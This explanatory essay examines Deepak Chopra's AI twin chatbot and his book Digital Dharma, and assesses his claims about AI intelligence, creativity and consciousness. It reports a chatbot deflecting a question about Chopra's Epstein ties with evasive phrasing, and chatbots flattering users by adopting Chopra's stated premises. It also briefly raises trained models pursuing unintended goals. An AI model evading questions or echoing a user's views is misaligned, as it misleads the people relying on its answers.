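Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, wrote the Religion News Service column after trying the chatbot. She first asked about spiritual practices and got generic replies about meditation and mindfulness, which she thought were fine. She then pointed out that gurus traditionally have obligations to their students and asked what obligations it had to her. The chatbot replied that it was "not a guru in the traditional sense".

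She then asked why she should follow Chopra's guidance given his contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which newly released emails had brought to public attention. The chatbot referred to "external affiliations or misunderstandings" and told her that what mattered was her own discernment and personal journey. When she asked whether Chopra's morality was irrelevant to his spiritual advice, it again referred her to her own awareness and reflection.

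Bucar argues that nobody is accountable for the chatbot's advice. A denomination can defrock a minister and an ethics board can investigate a complaint, she writes, but the wellness industry has no licensing boards or complaint processes, so someone who gets dangerous advice in a crisis has nobody to complain to. In her view, Chopra has automated a trade that already lacked safeguards. She also thinks such chatbots flatter their users, who need people to disagree with them if they are to grow spiritually. She returned to this in *Can an AI pastor be a true spiritual guide?* (Bucar, 2026), where she calls a chatbot a mirror and discusses a pastor who said he had almost died from listening to one.

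A handful of questions from one critic is a small test, and some of the answers are defensible. Software can't have obligations, and a chatbot that promised to look after Bucar would have misled her more than one that declined. But Chopra had been selling the product as more than software. On the podcast he called it a health coach, a mental coach, a guru and a personal friend. Prabhakaran quotes an article on Chopra's website in which he includes "therapist" and "guru" among the roles AI can fill. He can't reasonably claim a guru's authority for a chatbot that tells customers, when they ask, that it has no such duties to them.

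A company sells the service, consumer law applies to it, and American regulators can act against false health claims, so Bucar goes too far when she says that nobody is responsible. But the service lacks the oversight that doctors and therapists have, in which a board can examine a particular piece of advice and stop the person who gave it from practising. Chopra has a medical licence, but it isn't clear that a medical board could do anything about a conversation between his AI twin and a customer.

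The Epstein exchange also suggests that the chatbot does more than repeat what Chopra has written. Its phrase about external affiliations is unlikely to have come from his books on health and meditation. Either the language model composed it or the developers had prepared the chatbot for such questions.

### Chopra's case for the twin

Chopra's first argument is that one person can give only so many talks. His goal of reaching a billion people has stayed the same across Jiyo, the AI Foundation avatar and the current service. The publicist Lisa Braun Dubbels, whom Bucar quotes, describes the same advantage less kindly. She says that AI removes "the fundamental bottleneck of being human", so a teacher's persona can keep earning money without the teacher. Both descriptions are accurate. Bucar accepts that the service is cheap, and compares it with $300 an hour for a meditation teacher and $3,000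 for a weekend retreat.

His best point is probably about language. In Bloomberg's *For His 95th Book, Wellness Guru Deepak Chopra Goes All-In on AI*, he recalls visiting Lima, Peru, where translation used to be a "hassle" and people could now talk with the twin in Spanish. Unlike a translated book, the twin can also respond to a reader's own problem. When the Bloomberg reporter told it about stress over a deadline, it advised deep breaths, smaller tasks and meditation. The advice was "somewhat obvious" but close to what Chopra himself recommended in the interview, which suggests the twin can pass on his everyday advice reasonably well.

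He also argues that the United States has too few mental health providers and that AI is "the only way to fill the gap". The shortage is real, and human advisers can also do harm. AP's *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes a family in Chennai, India, who had lost a 27-year-old in a car crash. A well-known guru told the grieving mother that it was the work of karma, and the family found ChatGPT kinder. But the shortage of therapists doesn't show that AI is an effective substitute. Breathing exercises may help someone stressed about a deadline, but they are not a treatment for severe depression, and a service meant to fill the gap would have to distinguish between the two conditions. Chopra went further, telling CBS that with AI monitoring "you won't need to see a doctor most of the time".

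The twin was still operating in late August 2026, when AP described it as answering questions by drawing on his talks and writings. Very little information is available about how many people use it. Supertab, which sells the payment system, reported a 400 percent rise in conversions (visitors who become paying customers) after the site began selling short passes. That percentage means little without a starting figure. For example, an increase from one paying visitor in a thousand to five would be a 400 percent rise. The App Store page for the wider Chopra app showed 13 ratings, averaging 4.7 out of 5.

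Chopra and his partners do not appear to have published user numbers or a study of whether the twin makes people calmer or healthier. They could test this without much difficulty by randomly assigning volunteers to the twin, an ordinary meditation app or one of Chopra's books, then comparing their sleep and anxiety after a couple of months.

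## Digital Dharma and Chopra's views on AI, 2024–2026

*Digital Dharma*, Chopra's 95th book, came out on 17 September 2024, three months after he presented his AI twin at Cannes. In it, he argues that ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT can help people grow spiritually. In a podcast interview with Guy Kawasaki, *Deepak Chopra Becoming Your Own Guru in the Digital Age*, Chopra said that "no technology in decades can equal AI for expanding your awareness".

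He had been more guarded a few years earlier. When The Chopra Foundation (2021) announced an online summit on AI, he said that AI "could set us free" but that human evolution depended on "a technology of consciousness". In December 2023 he compared AI to the discovery of fire and called the free-for-all around new technology "kind of scary", as Lee (2023) reported in *Exploring Well-being, AI, and Web3 with Deepak Chopra*.

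Poirier's *Exclusive Interview with Deepak Chopra*, a magazine piece from April 2025, reports that the idea for the book came from a meeting with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Chopra then asked a chatbot for all the ways to resolve wars, make everyone prosperous and reverse climate change. He found the answers practical, but he told the podcast host Jay Shetty that world leaders lack the motivation to carry out such plans. If so, having a chatbot write more plans won't remove the main obstacle. But Chopra says AI can also change people. He told CBS News that nothing else could bring together a "critical mass" of people in search of health and joy.

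### What the book tells readers to do

Dharma is a Sanskrit term for duty or the right way of living, and Chopra uses it for a person's ideal path in life. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, *Digital Dharma* (2024) leads the reader through levels of human potential: survival and safety, emotional connection, self-worth, abundance, creativity, wisdom and cosmic consciousness. Shortly before publication, Chopra appeared on the podcast The One You Feed and compared his levels of dharma to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people generally see to food and safety before esteem and self-fulfilment. Chopra puts transcendence, which he equates with enlightenment, at the top. He said that people take different paths to it but that it is the same for everyone.

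At each level, the reader asks a chatbot questions. The book includes a self-assessment, exercises and a chapter on "the art of the prompt", and suggests using AI to break ambitions into steps or to work through painful memories. At the lower levels, users can usually tell whether this helps, for example by whether a plan for finding a safer flat works, but there is no agreed way to tell good advice from bad at the level of cosmic consciousness. Chopra said "You can't eat the menu" on The One You Feed, accepting that a chatbot can only point the way.

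One of the book's prompts reads "Please give me a mantra to meditate with today". ChatGPT suggests "Om Shanti", one of the best-known mantras, and explains that it can bring "a sense of inner peace". *Shanti* is Sanskrit for peace. The prompt includes nothing about the user, so the answer can hardly be personal guidance, but it is free. A Transcendental Meditation teacher assigns each student a mantra in private, and the Lancaster centre charged $1,000 for lessons. If the benefit comes from the repetition, a mantra from a chatbot should work as well.

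Altman's endorsement on the publisher's cover page for the book said that AI could help create "a more peaceful, just, sustainable, healthy, and joyful world" and that *Digital Dharma* "shows you a path". The first quotation is almost word for word a slogan that Chopra repeats in interviews and describes as his dream of more than forty years. Chopra told Bloomberg that Altman "loves to meditate, so we became good friends". Altman also had a commercial interest, since the book directs readers to products like his. His job title appeared beside the endorsement, so readers could take that interest into account.

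The trade magazine Publishers Weekly (2024) called *Digital Dharma*, Chopra's book about the value of consulting chatbots, "intermittently intriguing". AI wrote some sections from Chopra's prompts, and an appendix contains his exchanges with several AI programs on questions such as whether mathematics is a human construct. The reviewer thought these parts mostly showed that AI is good at "regurgitating self-help bromides and fuzzy mysticism", and preferred Chopra's own down-to-earth advice, such as noticing that anger has become a habit.

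Seven months after *Digital Dharma* came out, Chopra said on Shetty's podcast that he no longer trusted large language models, the systems the book recommends.

### "It's a database"

In September 2024 Chopra told CBS News, "The machine is not intelligent, OK? It's a database." He meant this partly as praise, saying that no single person has access to so much philosophy, science and religion, and comparing AI to Aladdin's lamp. On The One You Feed he said that AI was "not even intelligent" and that the letters should stand for "augmented human intelligence". By April 2025 his view had changed, and he told Shetty that AI would never be conscious but that "it's super intelligent".

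The later description is better. A database stores records and returns the ones that match a request. A language model composes text piece by piece, using billions of numbers set during training. It can reproduce some passages from memory, but most of what it writes is new wording. A database with no matching record returns nothing, while chatbots, as Chopra himself complains, make up an answer when they don't have one.

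AI systems have also produced mathematics that no database contained. In July 2024, two months before Chopra's remark, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The problems were new, so the system couldn't have looked up the answers. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

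Chopra could reply that this is still human intelligence because the systems learned from human writing, but mathematicians also learn from other people's work and still get credit for the new proofs they find.

### Creativity

Such results are also relevant to a second claim, about creativity. Chopra told Bloomberg in September 2024 that "your creativity will never be replaced by a machine", because machines are algorithms and "creativity is fundamentally breaking the algorithm". According to Jay Shetty's summary, he added in April 2025 that AI can simulate creativity but cannot originate it.

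If "breaking the algorithm" means going beyond what people already know how to do, AI has done it. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that another of its systems, AlphaEvolve, had found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of its kind, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, needed 49. AlphaEvolve worked by writing many candidate programs and building on the ones that scored best. Mathematicians had missed the method for more than fifty years, though Chopra might still call AlphaEvolve's work search rather than creativity.

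If the phrase means doing something no computation could do, then a computer can't do it, by definition. But Chopra would then have to show that people can. A painter's or mathematician's feeling of sudden inspiration doesn't show this, because the brain may be carrying out a process the person isn't aware of.

A weaker version of the claim is still defensible. When a machine proves a theorem, no person gets the experience of working it out, and people may keep writing poems for that experience whatever machines can write. Mathematics is also unusual because a program can check the answer, so success there is only indirect evidence about storytelling, which Chopra thinks sets humans apart. But he said "never" about creativity in general.

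### Consciousness

Chopra's claim that AI cannot be conscious is much harder to test. On Shetty's podcast he reached it by a long route through cosmology, which comes to roughly this:

1. Most of the universe is dark energy and dark matter, whose nature physicists don't know. Atoms consist of particles that behave as waves in a mathematical space. The universe is therefore "made of nothing".
2. Nobody can explain how chemical activity in the brain gives rise to experience. Philosophers call this the hard problem of consciousness.
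3. Consciousness therefore doesn't come from matter. It comes first, and the physical world is a projection of it, as Vedanta teaches.
4. A machine made of matter can't produce consciousness.

The first step confuses not knowing what something is with its being nothing. The second describes a real puzzle, but the third is only one of several responses to it. Many philosophers and neuroscientists expect a physical explanation, and others think consciousness is a basic feature of matter.

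Even if one accepts the third step, the fourth doesn't separate computers from people. A brain is made of matter too, and on Chopra's view it doesn't produce consciousness either. He says the brain filters a deeper consciousness, so he would need a reason why brain cells can do this and computer chips can't. That reason is harder to give because he also told Shetty that a person, a sofa and a galaxy differ only in their combinations of zeros and ones, which would seem to be true of a computer too.

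In October 2025 he gave a different kind of reason, saying in Marr (2025), *AI, Consciousness And Longevity*, that AI will never be conscious because it has "no subjectivity, no hunger ...". Lacking subjectivity is the same as lacking consciousness, so the first item only restates his claim. The others are more promising because they tie consciousness to having a body that has to keep itself alive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a related position without Chopra's metaphysics, arguing in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. But Chopra can't easily rest his case on biology, since he told Marr in the same conversation that "even the brain is a human construct".

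AI's mathematical results show what a system can do, but they don't settle whether there is anything it is like to be that system. Swami Sarvapriyananda of the Vedanta Society of New York, another follower of Vedanta, also separated ability from consciousness in October 2026. He said in IANS's *AI could be humanity's 4th great ego shock* (2026) that AI can do "what the greatest human mind can do, and better", but he did not conclude that it was conscious. He relied on Vedanta's distinction between mind and consciousness, as EconoTimes explained in *Swami Sarvapriyananda Says AI Skills Do Not Prove Consciousness* (2026). Chopra could therefore give up the database and creativity claims and keep his claim about consciousness.

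### Research assistant, health coach and guru

Chopra told CBS News in September 2024 that people could use AI as a research assistant, as a health coach "both physical and mental", and above all as a spiritual guide. Research is the least controversial of these uses. He told Marr that in the 1970s he spent three days in a New York library researching his wife's Mediterranean anaemia, and a chatbot can now find the same information at once.

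As a health coach, AI would draw on data from wearable devices. Chopra usually wears six, which track things like his blood glucose and sleep, and he predicts that digital treatments will replace drugs. His foundation's suicide-prevention project, Never Alone, used a chatbot to talk with teenagers. Chopra said on The One You Feed that it had held 20 million conversations and intervened in 6,000 cases of suicidal thinking. He didn't say how the foundation counted an intervention or what happened to the teenagers afterwards. He said that other AI platforms were better at dealing with depression, that this was probably "not our expertise", and that the project had moved towards education and community. This candid remark suggests more caution than his advice elsewhere, quoted by Prabhakaran, to tell a chatbot "Talk to me as if you are a trained psychologist".

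Chopra argues that an AI guru can pass on teaching without demanding worship of the teacher. He said on the same podcast that a traditional guru embodied the wisdom he taught, but that the role has become "more about the guru than about the wisdom". This is a sensible point from someone who had left the Maharishi's movement and described the atmosphere around the Maharishi as cultish, but it applies less well to a chatbot that bears Chopra's name and speaks in his voice.

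A chatbot may have the opposite fault and defer to its user. Chopra told Shetty that he had argued with several chatbots about where imagination comes from. When they cited parts of the brain, he told them to consider Vedanta and Buddhist philosophy and to treat consciousness as fundamental, and then "all the chatbots started supporting my argument based on the prompt". Similarly, when his AI cited photons as an objective reality, he objected that photons were human experiences, and according to Marr it corrected itself immediately.

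Chopra concluded that the chatbots had started with a bias towards physical explanations, and that better prompts had corrected it. But language models have a known tendency to agree with users' stated views, and they usually follow instructions to reason from a given premise. A materialist could probably have persuaded the chatbots to favour physical explanations again. Chopra could have tested this by giving the opposite instruction in a new conversation and seeing whether the chatbots supported that view too.

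One of his sample prompts has the same weakness. It appears in *Deepak Chopra Explains How AI Will Revolutionize Well-Being*, an interview published by IIN, a school for health coaches where he is chief wellness officer. The prompt begins by stating his belief in a soul that outlives the body, then asks for the scientific, philosophical and spiritual arguments and "a beautiful summary of the views on life after death". A reader who wanted to learn something unwelcome would do better to leave out the statement of belief. Bucar's worry that chatbots flatter people who need someone to disagree with them especially applies here, because Chopra teaches this way of prompting as a skill.

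### Bias, regulation and "doomsday scenarios"

Chopra also uses "bias" in the more familiar sense. In April 2025 he said that "even AI has selection bias" and listed gender, race and science among the subjects affected. Researchers can measure gender and racial bias, for example by comparing a system's error rates for men and women. The supposed scientific bias is a disagreement about metaphysics, which no similar test would resolve.

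Shortform, a company that summarises podcasts, paraphrases Chopra as wanting a grassroots movement, rather than reliance on government, to make sure that AI benefits everyone. He told IIN that "all you need is a collective agreement and consortium" to restrict AI to ethical purposes, and noted that governments, corporations and the AI industry were already talking. So he doesn't exclude governments, but he hasn't said what the agreement would forbid or who would enforce it. IIN reports that his confidence in proper policing came from conversations with Altman and other people in the field, who would themselves have to follow the rules.

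The event "We the Future", at the United Nations headquarters in New York on 26 July 2023, took a similar approach. Chopra and Machaiah, his partner in Jiyo and Cyberhuman, were two of its seven co-chairs. The programme, We The Future's *The Future of AI and the SDGs* (2023), lists the UN's 17 development goals with "AI for" before each, from "AI for Poverty" to "AI for Life Below Water". The round table had four hours, about 14 minutes per goal. Its organisers hoped to "positively disrupt humanity and save the world", and mentioned risks only by saying that the technology was raising questions about its effect on society.

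When *Digital Dharma* came out, Chopra told CBS News that some people might prefer to dwell on "doomsday scenarios" but that he wanted to look at the positives. In April 2025, however, he said AI "in principle could cause human extinction", and that October he told Marr that without emotional and spiritual growth "we are doomed to extinction". He has mentioned the dangers of cyberwarfare, election interference, poisoned food chains, hacked pacemakers and attacks on nuclear plants. He thinks the underlying problem is that people with "medieval minds" have modern technology.

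Spiritual growth is a weak defence against these dangers. Chopra hopes for a critical mass of better people, but a few others could still attack a nuclear plant, so the plant would still need good security. He also told IIN that AI could help prevent its own misuse, which is reasonable because software can look for intrusions.

All of Chopra's examples involve people who misuse AI on purpose. Much of AI safety research concerns a different danger, that a capable system will pursue something neither its makers nor its users wanted. Chopra comes closest to this in his view, as Jay Shetty reports it, that spiritually enlightened people should develop AI because the technology will mirror their ideals. But developers can't simply copy their values into a model. They reward some kinds of behaviour in training, and the model may learn something other than what they intended. It doesn't have to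 be conscious to cause harm in this way. Chopra doesn't say how anyone would detect such a fault, or who could stop a company from releasing the system.

### Chopra's standing in 2026

In early 2026 the US Justice Department released about 3.5 million documents relating to Jeffrey Epstein, whom Bucar had asked Chopra's chatbot about. Voice of San Diego reported that Chopra and Epstein corresponded frequently from 2016 to 2019, years after Epstein's conviction, and that some messages included sexual talk about "cute girls". It added that the messages do not prove wrongdoing by Chopra. In a statement on 4 February, Chopra denied involvement in "any criminal or exploitative conduct" and condemned abuse (New India Abroad, 2026). He acknowledged that some of the emails showed "poor judgment in tone", which he said he regretted.

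The University of California, San Diego, said that Chopra's unpaid post as a voluntary clinical professor, which carried no active duties, was expected to end on 30 June 2026. KPBS's *UCSD to cut ties with Deepak Chopra over Epstein connection* (2026) presents this as a response to the documents. The university called any association with Epstein "regrettable" but declined to comment on personnel matters, so its statement doesn't show whether it ended the appointment early or let it expire. The title had been useful to Chopra. For example, The One You Feed introduced him by it in 2024.

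The reaction among spiritual organisations was probably more damaging. According to Religion Watch's *Epstein scandals lead to New Age cancelling and calls for accountability* (2026), the Shift Network, the Association for Spiritual Integrity and Mindvalley condemned his remarks or cancelled his appearances, and New Age influencers led the calls to drop him. Physicists and sceptics had criticised Chopra for decades without much effect on his audience, but these organisations and influencers shared that audience.

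### Awakening in the Final Chapter

Chopra published two books in 2026. Penguin Random House released *Awakening* (2026), a guide to personal transformation, on 6 January, before his statement about the Epstein documents. His own company, Deepak Chopra LLC, published *Awakening in the Final Chapter* (Chopra, 2026), a meditation on old age, on 8 September. The second book is only 104 pages long, so the change of publisher doesn't necessarily mean that a larger publisher had turned him down.

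The book presents ageing as an awakening to wisdom, love and freedom. In an accompanying essay, which Fortune published on 30 September, Chopra asked entrepreneurs whether they had planned their "final exit" and wrote of "the grief of a body aging on schedule". In 1993 he had written that readers could tell their bodies not to age. He hasn't given up that idea altogether, since he told Marr in 2025 that people could have "the biology of youth and the wisdom of experience".

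Chopra also wrote in the essay that experience goes out of date, as anyone who ran "a knowledge-work team the year before last" would know, but wisdom remains. Wisdom, he wrote, is "not a bigger database of situations". Two years earlier, he had used the same word about AI, recommending chatbots as spiritual guides because they were a database of all human knowledge.
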